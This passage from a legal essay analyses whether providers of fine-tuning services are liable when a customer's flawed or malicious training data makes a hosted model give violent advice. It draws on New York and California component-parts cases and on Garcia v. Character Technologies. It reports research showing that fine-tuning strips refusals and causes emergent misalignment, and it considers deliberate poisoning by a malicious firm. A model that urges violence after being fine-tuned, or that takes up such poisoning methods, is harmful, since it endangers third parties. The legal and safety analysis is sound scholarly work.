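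*Robinson* rests on two reasons. The first, that a manufacturer cannot monitor its machines after selling them, does not apply to a hosted model. The second, that whoever deliberately disables a safety feature should be responsible for the result, still applies to a customer who sets out to make a harmful model, but not to one who unknowingly buys faulty training examples.

The provider also sells the means of alteration and makes the alteration itself, as if Reed-Prentice had offered to cut the gates and sent its own staff to do it. This matters to New York courts. In a case about a machine made by a company called Smithe, an appeal court required a trial, partly because it was unclear whether Smithe had "performed or authorized that alteration". New York also makes an exception for products purposely built to work without a safety feature. The neighbour could invoke it, but a provider that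 expects safety training to survive fine-tuning, and tests for it afterwards, has a good argument that its model was not built that way.

A gate is also separate from the moulds, whereas safety training is spread through the same weights as the model's other abilities. Anyone can see a hole in a gate, but ordinary use of a fine-tuning service can damage safety training without the customer noticing. This makes safety training more like the plastic shield in *Hoover*. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken refusals, so the neighbour can argue that the guard was too fragile for a use the provider advertised.

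The comparison with removed guards fits emergent misalignment less well than it fits lost refusals. Removing a guard exposes a blade that was already there, but the original GPT-4o did not volunteer violent advice in the experiments. The provider would say that the firm's data created the danger. The neighbour could reply that OpenAI itself found that turning up a single internal feature made the original model misaligned, which suggests that the danger was already present. This would help him with the first reason in *Soler*, which requires a defect that existed before the alteration.

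The neighbour would probably do better to challenge the design of the fine-tuning service, because he can point to cheap alternatives, such as lowering the learning rate or mixing safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of its answers to harmful requests got the worst possible score. Adding 100 safety examples cut this to 23.0%, still far above the original model's rate. That experiment measured refusals, though, so he would need separate evidence that adding safety examples prevents unprompted violent advice.

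### The customer chose the data

The provider can answer that it ran the computers but did not decide what the model learned. The customer picked the examples, knew what the product was for and decided who could use it. Builders have a similar defence. In *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co.* (1924), New York's highest court held that a contractor may rely on the plans it has agreed to follow, unless they are so plainly defective that an ordinary careful builder would see the danger. Thousands of working code samples with hidden flaws do not look plainly dangerous. But a builder who knows that a certain kind of plan sometimes makes a whole house collapse has less excuse for not checking, and providers have known since 2025 that flawed training data can sometimes make a model broadly harmful.

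The provider would also quote Qi and colleagues' remark that fine-tuning may break the causal link to the upstream developer, by which they meant the model's creator. If Microsoft fine-tunes one of OpenAI's models for a customer, OpenAI can argue that others intervened after it had finished its work. Microsoft would find that argument harder to make, because it ran the training itself. The remark is also a suggestion by computer scientists and a legal scholar about unsettled law, not a court ruling.

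The same paper supports a better argument for reducing the provider's share of the fault. Qi and colleagues write that a company fine-tuning a tutoring app for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did, instead of relying on the developer's work. A jury that accepts this might assign the provider only a small percentage of the fault, as the *Liriano* jury did with the manufacturer. Robinson and Liriano also had more reason to pursue the manufacturer, because workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their employers, whereas the neighbour can sue the software firm directly.

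### What a warning would have to say

A general statement that customers remain responsible for safety is like the sign that mentions only the steep hill. To be useful to the firm, a warning would have to describe the unexpected danger and give it a way to avoid it:

- Flawed examples on one subject can make the model give harmful advice on others, including to users who did not ask for it.
- The training graphs will not reveal this.
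- The customer should scan its data, and test the model on unrelated subjects using the same standing instructions and answer format as the real product.
- A lower learning rate reduces the risk, and so does limiting the assistant to the task it was trained for.

The duty to warn after a sale also matters, because a customer may have trained its model before anyone knew about the effect. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals confirmed that manufacturers must warn about dangers they learn of after the sale. The Third Restatement requires such a warning if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach the people at risk. Not every state has settled the point, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found no governing precedent in that state.

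A provider could meet this duty far more easily than Hobart could. Hobart's grinder had first gone to a different supermarket, and Hobart would have had to trace it decades later. A provider has contact details for every customer and can put a notice on the page where they manage their models. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) suggests that a developer may have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material. Her example involves deliberate misuse, but a provider that learns of accidental damage has at least as good a reason to tell its customers, who would want to know.

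None of these warnings would reach the neighbour, because he does not use the assistant. Only the man who attacked him would read a notice on its screen. But according to the New York Court of Appeals, the duty to warn extends to third persons whom a missing warning exposes to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. The neighbour can therefore complain that the provider failed to warn the firm, though the warning would have protected him only if the firm had acted on it.

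### How the neighbour's case would come out

The table covers cases where the court treats the hosted model as a product, the injury happened after mid-2025, and the neighbour can prove the fine-tuning caused the violent advice.

| Rule | Unaware firm | Careless firm | Malicious firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, defective design | Uncertain, since the firm did not bypass a safeguard on purpose | Uncertain for the same reason | Provider probably wins unless its continuing control defeats the defence |
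| New York, failure to warn | Strong claim | Depends on whether the firm would have listened | Weak claim, since the firm wanted the danger |
| New Jersey, defective design | Jury decides whether the provider could have prevented the harm | Same, with more fault for the firm | Jury decides, and good disguise helps the provider |
| Third Restatement, defective design | Depends on a reasonable safer design | Same, with more fault for the firm | Provider may win if the scheme was too unusual and costly to stop |

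If the firm was unaware, the neighbour's best claim in New York is that the provider failed to warn. A firm that bought its data from a reputable supplier would probably have acted on a clear warning, and under the Second Circuit's approach the provider would have to produce evidence that the firm would have ignored it. The careless firm had already skipped a routine security scan, which the provider could use as evidence that it would have ignored a warning too. A warning would not have stopped the malicious firm, and might even have shown it how to make the model harmful.

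New York and New Jersey differ most over the malicious firm. In New York, the provider can argue that the firm deliberately did what Plastic Jewel did, and that the provider isn't liable even if it could have foreseen this. In New Jersey, the neighbour can take the same facts to a jury if he shows that a reasonable precaution would have stopped the firm or reduced the danger. But if a New York court decides that a hosted model never leaves the provider's control, *Robinson* would not apply, and the law in the two states would be much more similar.

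Control could also determine the date used to judge foreseeability. Under New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, which cite *Soler*, jurors decide whether an alteration was foreseeable when the product left the defendant's control. If a provider can treat the end of training as a sale, the foreseeability of harm from a model fine-tuned in 2024 would be judged by what was known then, which favours the provider. The neighbour would reply that the provider still controlled the model on the day of the attack.

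## Valves, silicone and chemicals: when a component supplier answers for the finished product

Reed-Prentice and Hobart sold finished machines and argued that somebody else had changed them. A provider can also argue that its model is a component, not a finished product, and that the software firm that built the assistant from it is liable for the result. Lawyers call this the component-parts defence. It has protected suppliers of valves, silicone and Teflon, in some cases even though the supplier knew what its customer was making.

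### What section 5 says

Section 5 of the Third Restatement on products liability makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The seller "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

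The Restatement of 1965 gives raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic as a simple example of a defective component. Fischer (2002) contrasts this example with the usual outcome, in which suppliers of raw materials are not held liable, and remarks that the decisions often look confused and contradictory.

Substantial participation is harder to define. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp* (2001), a worker at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis lost parts of his hand in a metal press. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, a beam that stops the line when anything crosses it. The factory's layout put another company's robot inside the beam, so the curtain had to stay off. Komatsu's technician had installed the presses, but Komatsu had not designed the layout. A federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised the component-parts defence.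 The Tennessee court said it did, and adopted the Restatement's commentary on the defence's limits.

Under that commentary, a seller participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the buyer's product, helps change the product so that the part fits, or has a large role in deciding which part the buyer uses. A seller does not participate substantially just by building a part to the buyer's specifications or by giving technical services or advice about the part.

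According to the commentary, suppliers are protected because they would otherwise have to scrutinise products they had no role in developing and second-guess the company already responsible for them.

### Implants, warships and a foundry

Many of the leading cases involve medical implants. In the 1980s a Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants partly from Du Pont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued Du Pont. Courts in several states ruled for Du Pont. One federal court reasoned that ruling against Du Pont would force suppliers "to retain an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business".

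In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a California appeals court excused a supplier of silicone for breast implants from liability, although it knew what the silicone was for. In *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court listed the four conditions behind that decision. The material must not be inherently dangerous, the supplier must sell it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing must change it substantially, and the supplier must have only a limited role in the finished product. An AI provider could argue that it meets the first and third conditions because its base model is safe and fine-tuning changes it. But a small software firm is not a sophisticated buyer of AI, and a provider that trains, tests and hosts the finished model has more than a limited role.

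*O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012) concerned valves and pumps that Crane and Warren had sold to the U.S. Navy during the Second World War. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs on an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, breathed asbestos dust, and died decades later of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. The dust came from insulation and replacement gaskets that other companies had made. His family argued that Crane and Warren could foresee the Navy's use of asbestos with their equipment. The California Supreme Court held that foreseeability was not enough to make them liable, in strict liability or in negligence. Otherwise, the court wrote, companies that sell matches would have to warn about dynamite. The equipment could work without asbestos, and the Navy had chosen to use asbestos with it.

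The court recognised two exceptions, each based on an earlier case. A manufacturer is liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, as when power tools ground metal and abrasive discs into toxic dust. The tools had no use without the discs, which were harmless on their own. A manufacturer is also liable if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. In the case behind this second exception, a company designed a shaker bin for a specific spot in a factory. Its designer visited the site but didn't notice the rotating shaft overhead, which later caught a worker's arm.

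Emergent misalignment resembles the grinding dust. Neither GPT-4o nor a file of insecure code alone produces advice to attack a neighbour, but training the model on the file can. The provider would reply that the tools made dust every time anyone used them, whereas most fine-tuning jobs do no harm. That distinction is fair, but *O'Neil* also rests on reasons that do not fit a hosting provider. The court said that makers of separate products usually have no continuing relationship, cannot press each other to make safer products, and earn nothing from each other's sales. A provider deals with the firm for as long as the assistant runs, can refuse to train or host the model, and charges for its use.

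Flavio Ramos worked for decades in a metal foundry and developed scarring of the lungs. He blamed fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand and limestone used for moulds. The suppliers said they had only sold ingredients for the foundry's products. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that the component-parts defence did not apply, because Ramos alleged that he was hurt by the materials themselves while using them as the suppliers intended, rather than by a finished product. The court sent the case back, and Ramos still had to prove a defect or a failure to warn.

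The neighbour could argue that the firm used the provider's model exactly as intended, by fine-tuning it. This is only partly convincing, because the finished assistant, not the training process, led to his injury. *Ramos* would fit better if the training process had hurt someone.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), five companies had sold the Navy turbines, pumps and blowers, often without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had worked around the equipment died of cancer. Unlike the valves in *O'Neil*, this equipment needed asbestos to work as intended. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The Court rejected both a broader rule based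 on foreseeability and complete immunity for companies that had not supplied the asbestos. It reasoned that the maker of the main product often understands the combined danger better than the maker of a part.

The decision binds courts only in maritime cases, but New York's highest court had applied a similar rule to Crane in 2016. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch asked whether sellers of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He also suspected that the manufacturers were in court because the asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune. A provider sued alongside an insolvent firm would likewise complain that it was in court because the other firm could not pay.

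A fine-tuning service is useless without a customer's data, so the neighbour can argue that the service requires the added part. But it does not require flawed data, and most fine-tuned models are not dangerous. The *DeVries* rule would therefore help him mainly against a provider that had reason to suspect this particular job, for example because the model scored badly on the provider's own safety test.

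### Relying on the buyer to deal with the danger

Under the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, a supplier that must warn about a danger can sometimes rely on its buyer to pass the warning on. *Webb* is California's leading case.

Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, from a South African mine to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled Johns-Manville's pipes from 1969 to 1979 and developed mesothelioma. A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to other companies. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, reasoning that the company did not have to warn a manufacturer as expert as Johns-Manville.

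The California Supreme Court disagreed. To use the defence, a supplier must prove that it warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could warn people effectively itself.

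Johns-Manville had known about the dangers of asbestos since the 1930s and had its own research department, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesperson had even told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. Similarly, the software firm knows that insecure code exposes systems to hackers and that chatbots make mistakes, but it may not know that training on such code can make a chatbot urge violence. A provider that never explained the connection could not easily call the firm a sophisticated intermediary.

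Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule. She would require a supplier that gives no warning to know that its buyer is actually aware of the danger, because warning the buyer takes so little effort. Her argument is even stronger for a provider, which can easily reach every customer.

The buyer can also act on a warning as well as repeat it. In an earlier California case about ski bindings that failed to release, the manufacturer had told a rental shop that its bindings did not work with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat them. The court held that this was enough. A provider that told the firm to test its assistant on unrelated subjects, and explained how, would have a similar defence to a failure-to-warn claim. The defence would weaken if the provider later learned that the firm was ignoring the advice.

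### Whether a hosted model is a component

These rules apply to products, and a hosted model may not be one. Berbari and Laws, in an article for lawyers on AI products, point out that the product liability statutes of Tennessee and Ohio cover only tangible things. A Tennessee court might therefore never reach the rule in *Davis*. In 2022, a federal court in California similarly treated Airbnb's app as a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* argues that AI systems are like other products because companies design, market and sell them for specific functions. A federal judge in Florida has let a claim against Google as a component maker go forward.

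If the model is a service, the neighbour still has a negligence claim. The provider would cite the part of *O'Neil* that rejected a duty of care. The neighbour would answer that Crane had not made or supplied the product that hurt O'Neil.

If the model is a product, the court must decide which model is the component. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026), which counts fine-tuning tools and safety filters among the components of an AI system, notes that the answer depends on the level of abstraction. The provider would say the component is the base model, which was safe when the firm chose it. The neighbour would say it is the fine-tuned model, since that is the one the firm's software calls. On his description, the component was already dangerous when the provider began supplying it, so he can use the first part of section 5 without proving substantial participation.

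The neighbour's description is closer to how the service works, but the provider has a sensible answer. Suppose a café sends its own beans to a roaster, and neither knows the beans contain arsenic. The roaster returns poisonous coffee, yet most people would blame whoever supplied the beans. The firm's data supplier is in the bean supplier's position, and the neighbour could sue it too, although a court may doubt that a file of code is a product.

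The comparison fails in one respect, because roasting does not create arsenic, whereas training a model on flawed code can make it give violent advice. The Restatement protects a supplier that builds a part to the buyer's specifications only from liability for substantial participation, not from liability for a defect in the part itself. The provider could still invoke the older rule that a contractor may follow plans that are not plainly dangerous.

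### Whether weak resistance to fine-tuning is a defect

If the court accepts the provider's description, the neighbour must find a defect in the base model. The obvious one is again that its safety training is too fragile for the fine-tuning the provider sells. California is one of the states that use the ordinary-consumer test, and few customers would expect training a model on bad code to make it give advice about violence.

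The provider would answer that a model sold for retraining has to change when someone retrains it. According to the Restatement, a basic raw material such as sand or kerosene cannot be defectively designed, and a general-purpose model has some of the same versatility. The comparison is weak because the developer deliberately gave the model safety training, which has no equivalent in a raw material.

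The provider's stronger argument is that nobody has shown how to build a better base model. The neighbour could cite the open-weight models that mostly did not become broadly harmful when fine-tuned on insecure code. But the effect tends to be stronger in more capable models, so a safer model might be less useful. The proven remedies change the training process rather than the base model, which gives the neighbour another reason to challenge the fine-tuning service instead.

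The neighbour can avoid much of this by arguing that the supplier failed to give an adequate warning, since that also makes a component defective. Under the Restatement, a supplier need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. But training a model to write code is one of the most common reasons to use a fine-tuning service, and this buyer is not sophisticated about the danger.

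### Whether running the job is substantial participation

The provider would start with the wording of section 5, which requires the seller to have taken part in integrating the component into the product's design. In a self-service fine-tuning job, the firm chooses the base model, writes or buys the examples, and designs the assistant. Its training file works like a set of specifications, and running that file through the provider's computers is the kind of technical service that the commentary excuses. The provider hosts the model only after the firm has made these choices.

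The British law firm Farrer & Co, in *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, thinks providers of off-the-shelf systems will be hard to hold liable, partly because they are unlikely to know what a customer plans to do. A fine-tuning provider can learn more about those plans because it holds the training data. But it could not tell from 6,000 coding examples that the assistant will discuss quarrels between neighbours.

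The neighbour would say that in the valve and silicone cases someone else assembled the product. Here the provider does the integration itself, using the firm's data to change the model's behaviour, and it also chooses the default settings. If the firm accepted the default learning rate, Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that one of the provider's own choices helped make the assistant dangerous. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe how American claimants attribute harm from AI to a design choice instead of misuse, an argument that fits a default setting well.

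The neighbour has a further argument when the provider hosts the model. The appeals court in *Ramos* said the defence protects suppliers that "did not exercise control over the end product", and a hosting provider has that control. OpenAI and Microsoft already test customers' models, so they can hardly call checking them an impossible burden.

For self-service jobs, the wording of section 5 favours the provider, because it made no decision about this particular assistant. But the reasons behind the rule favour the neighbour, since they depend on the supplier being unable to see or influence the finished product. A court that cares mainly about the wording will probably protect the provider from liability for participation, though not for a defective component or its own carelessness. Microsoft's Programmed Training would be an easier case for the provider, because the customer also writes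 the training loop.

Courts should also be slow to treat safety checks as participation, because screening a file for danger is different from helping to decide what the product should do. If scanning data and testing models made a provider a co-designer, the provider could reduce its liability by checking less.

### The firm answers for its own assistant

The component-parts defence assumes that the company that assembled the product will answer for it. If the assistant is a product, the firm is its assembler. *O'Neil* confirms that an assembler in California is strictly liable even when the defect is in a part another company supplied. Injured bystanders, who would include the neighbour, can also bring strict liability claims in California. The firm could therefore be liable even in the unaware version, where it has a good defence to negligence. It might then seek contribution from the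 provider or the data supplier.

The firm is also responsible for how it deploys the assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and said it made no difference whether the information came from a web page or a chatbot. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

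*Moffatt* does not bind American courts, and it concerned a customer who lost money because he believed a false statement. The neighbour did not rely on anything the assistant said and was physically injured, so he needs a different kind of negligence claim. *Moffatt* is still useful against the excuse that the assistant, or the model underneath it, acted on its own.

### Dividing the loss along the supply chain

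In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, draws five factors from the component cases for deciding which of the companies behind an AI system should be liable. The table applies her factors to two versions of the running example, a self-service job and one that the provider's engineers designed. In April 2024 OpenAI announced a service of the second kind, assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff help a customer with training data, evaluations and settings.

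| Factor | Self-service job | Job designed by the provider's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Provider understands models, firm understands code | Provider understands models and has studied the firm's code |
| Most efficient moment for a precaution | Firm can scan its data, provider can set safer defaults and test the result | Engineers can do all of this |
| Context of deployment | Firm knows the assistant will discuss any topic, provider may not | Both know |
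| Whether the supplier should foresee the use and the risk | Provider knows the general risk but not the product | Provider knows both |
| Participation in the outcome | Firm makes the choices, provider runs the training | They make the choices together |

Botero Arcila does not give the factors fixed weights, so a jury could not use them to calculate percentages. They do show why putting all the liability on one company is unattractive for a self-service job, where each company could have taken a precaution that the other could not easily take. In a separate report for Mozilla, she proposes that companies along the chain should normally share liability if the claimant can show fault, and that claimants should get easier access to evidence and some relief from the burden of proof. She would keep stricter liability for some cases. The neighbour would benefit from easier access to evidence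 because the two companies hold most of it.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, puts more weight on control. Zhang argues that fine-tuning restructures what a model can do and that the law should stop treating it as ordinary use. Liability would follow each party's actual control over the change, with duties to disclose risks and keep records. For a hosted model, liability would still have to be divided between the customer, who controls the data, and the provider, who controls the training system.

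If the provider's engineers designed the fine-tuning job, the provider would probably lose its component-parts defence. They would have helped choose the base model and adapt the assistant, and both tasks are close to the Restatement's examples of substantial participation. The shaker-bin case is also an unfavourable precedent for the provider, because an engineer who reviewed the firm's 6,000 examples and missed the security flaws would be in much the same position as the designer who missed the shaft. The neighbour would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect led to the attack.

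In the unaware version, the neighbour could then recover from both companies if the assistant counts as a product. On a self-service job, his best claim against the provider would again be failure to warn. In the careless version, the engineers' involvement would also change how a jury divides the fault. A firm has little excuse for skipping a security scan when working on its own, but quite a good one if it skipped the scan because the provider's experts were handling the data.

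The component-parts defence works best against claims over the malicious firm's model. If the firm used a self-service fine-tuning tool, the provider supplied a sound base model, took no part in the scheme and could not have prevented it with a warning. Unless the court treats the fine-tuned model as the component, the neighbour would need to prove that the provider's checks were careless. If the firm had instead deceived the provider's engineers into helping, the engineers would still have participated in the design. The provider would then have to argue that the deception was a superseding cause, or that reasonable engineers would have missed it too.

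## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a model supplier sued as a component maker

In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother sue Google as a component maker over the death of her 14-year-old son in Florida, under the section 5 rule that has protected suppliers of valves and silicone. No American court has come closer to deciding whether the supplier of a language model is liable for another company's chatbot, but the case settled before her allegations were tested against evidence.

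### The companies and the claims

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the facts as Megan Garcia alleged them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters.

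In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the startup's model. Google also rehired both founders.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with that character.

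Garcia sued the startup, its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, product liability, unfair trade practices and wrongful death. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

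### Google as a component maker

Garcia had to allege that Google supplied a component and took a substantial part in building it into the app. Her allegation that Google had made technology like LaMDA's public fell short, because Conway held that a company does not supply a component just because someone else uses similar technology. Conway cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the model underneath it "was invented and initially built at Google", and Conway found these allegations sufficient.

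On participation, Conway relied mainly on the cloud services. Garcia alleged that Google's processors were necessary to build and maintain the model, and that without them the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with an earlier Florida case in which the court found no substantial participation by a supplier that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led the boy to take its words too seriously.

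This is the weakest part of the ruling. Designing seats with a carmaker seems to involve a supplier more in the product's design than renting out processors does. The Third Restatement's commentary also excuses a supplier that merely provides technical services, and the court did not discuss that commentary. An appeals court might well have wanted evidence that Google's staff helped decide how the app would behave.

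Google had argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that it was only an investor and service provider. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports that after the ruling, a Google spokesperson said the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Evidence supporting that denial would probably have defeated the component claim, but a judge cannot weigh evidence on a motion to dismiss.

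In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the court's reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it, leading model makers to stop letting outsiders customise their models. That overstates the ruling, since a claimant must still prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But his concern does apply to fine-tuning services, because they let outsiders customise models.

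### Aiding and abetting

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing. An aiding and abetting claim requires an underlying wrong by someone else, actual knowledge of it, and substantial help in committing it. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong is not enough. Courts have refused to hold banks liable for ignoring warning signs in a fraudster's account, but have let a claim continue where a bank's own investigators had looked into the account and found unusual activity.

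Conway compared Google to the second kind of bank because Garcia alleged that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's dangers. Goldman points out that the judge could not yet consider anything Google or the startup had done since 2021 to correct those dangers.

Routine business services don't count as substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by offering the attackers' organisation the same service they offered everyone else. Conway treated Google's services differently because they were available only to sophisticated customers and, as alleged, "were catered to fit" the startup's needs.

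A self-service fine-tuning platform is much more like Twitter, because the provider offers every customer the same tools. As with negligent entrustment, the neighbour would have to show that the provider knew about this particular assistant. He would also have to show a wrong by the firm, which is harder in the version where the firm is unaware. Distributing a defective assistant might count as a wrong, because Conway held that a company can aid and abet the distribution of a defective product if it actually knows of the defect.

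### When software counts as a product

Florida imposes strict liability only for products, and the defendants said Character.AI was a service. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product, because the harm came from its expressive content. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product, because the claimant alleged that the app had distracted the driver who hit him.

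Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's claims, treating the app as a product to the extent that she complained about its design, but not about the ideas the characters expressed. Her design complaints included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and the absence of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects.

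The neighbour's most natural complaint, that the assistant told a man to attack him, is about words, and *Wilson* is an awkward precedent for it. This gives the neighbour another reason to challenge the design of the fine-tuning service instead. Goldman considers the distinction between words and design illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point, but someone writes a game's story and intends players to see it, whereas nobody chose what the assistant would say in the unaware and careless versions. When training on faulty database code leads an assistant to encourage violence, the result looks more like a malfunction than the expression of an idea.

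A provider could also argue that it only gives access to the model and never sells it. This may not help much in Florida, because Conway noted that the state's supreme court had extended strict liability to cover businesses that lease out products and injuries to bystanders.

A Rhode Island case is closer to hosted software. In *Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025), a company ran an online service that let residents send anonymous tips to the police. Doe alleged that someone had used it to send false tips about him, which led officers to confront him aggressively. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court accepted his negligent design claim against the company as a product liability claim. The company's customer was the city, so Doe was not a party to their arrangement, just as the neighbour is not a party to the firm's contract with the provider.

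Courts elsewhere disagree. A California judge decided in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but later that year a federal judge in the same state held that specific features of social media platforms could be products. A provider's status may therefore depend on which court hears the case and which feature the neighbour blames.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the startup could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett asked whether any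 human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model.

Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. Both criticisms are reasonable, and Conway left the issue open for later in the case.

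Even a court that treats chatbot output as speech might not accept this defence from a fine-tuning provider. In the unaware and careless versions, neither the provider nor the firm wanted to express hostility to the neighbour, so the defence would have to rest on the user's right to hear advice to attack someone. Few judges would want to protect that right. The malicious firm could call the output its own expression, but it would then be accepting responsibility for it.

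### A settlement, and few later rulings

Judge Conway refused on 15 July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 but disclosed few of its terms. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

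As a result, no jury decided what Google had supplied, and no appeals court reviewed the component ruling. Other judges may find the order persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with a new claim against the startup now has a strong reason to look for a solvent supplier to sue.

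No later decision appears to have applied Conway's component ruling to another model supplier. Most of the chatbot rulings since then have been procedural:

- In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits that accuse ChatGPT of causing psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).
- In April a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while related state cases continued, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
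- In July Google lost its attempt to end a defamation suit over false statements by its own AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge left the new questions about AI for later.

OpenAI has won one case on the evidence, *Walters v. OpenAI*, which was decided two days before the *Garcia* order was filed. A Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, relying on OpenAI's warnings to users and its extensive efforts to reduce errors. A warning to the assistant's user would do little to protect the neighbour, but a provider with good records of its checks could use *Walters* to argue that it was careful.

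Providers could learn more from two pending suits. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Like the neighbour, Adams was the victim of someone else's conversations with a chatbot. Microsoft's position resembles Google's in *Garcia*.

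The other is *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Rinkerman, the complaint claims negligent entrustment on the ground that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling for the claimant would increase the legal risk for fine-tuning providers, which can suspend a customer just as easily.

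### Google's alleged role and a provider's

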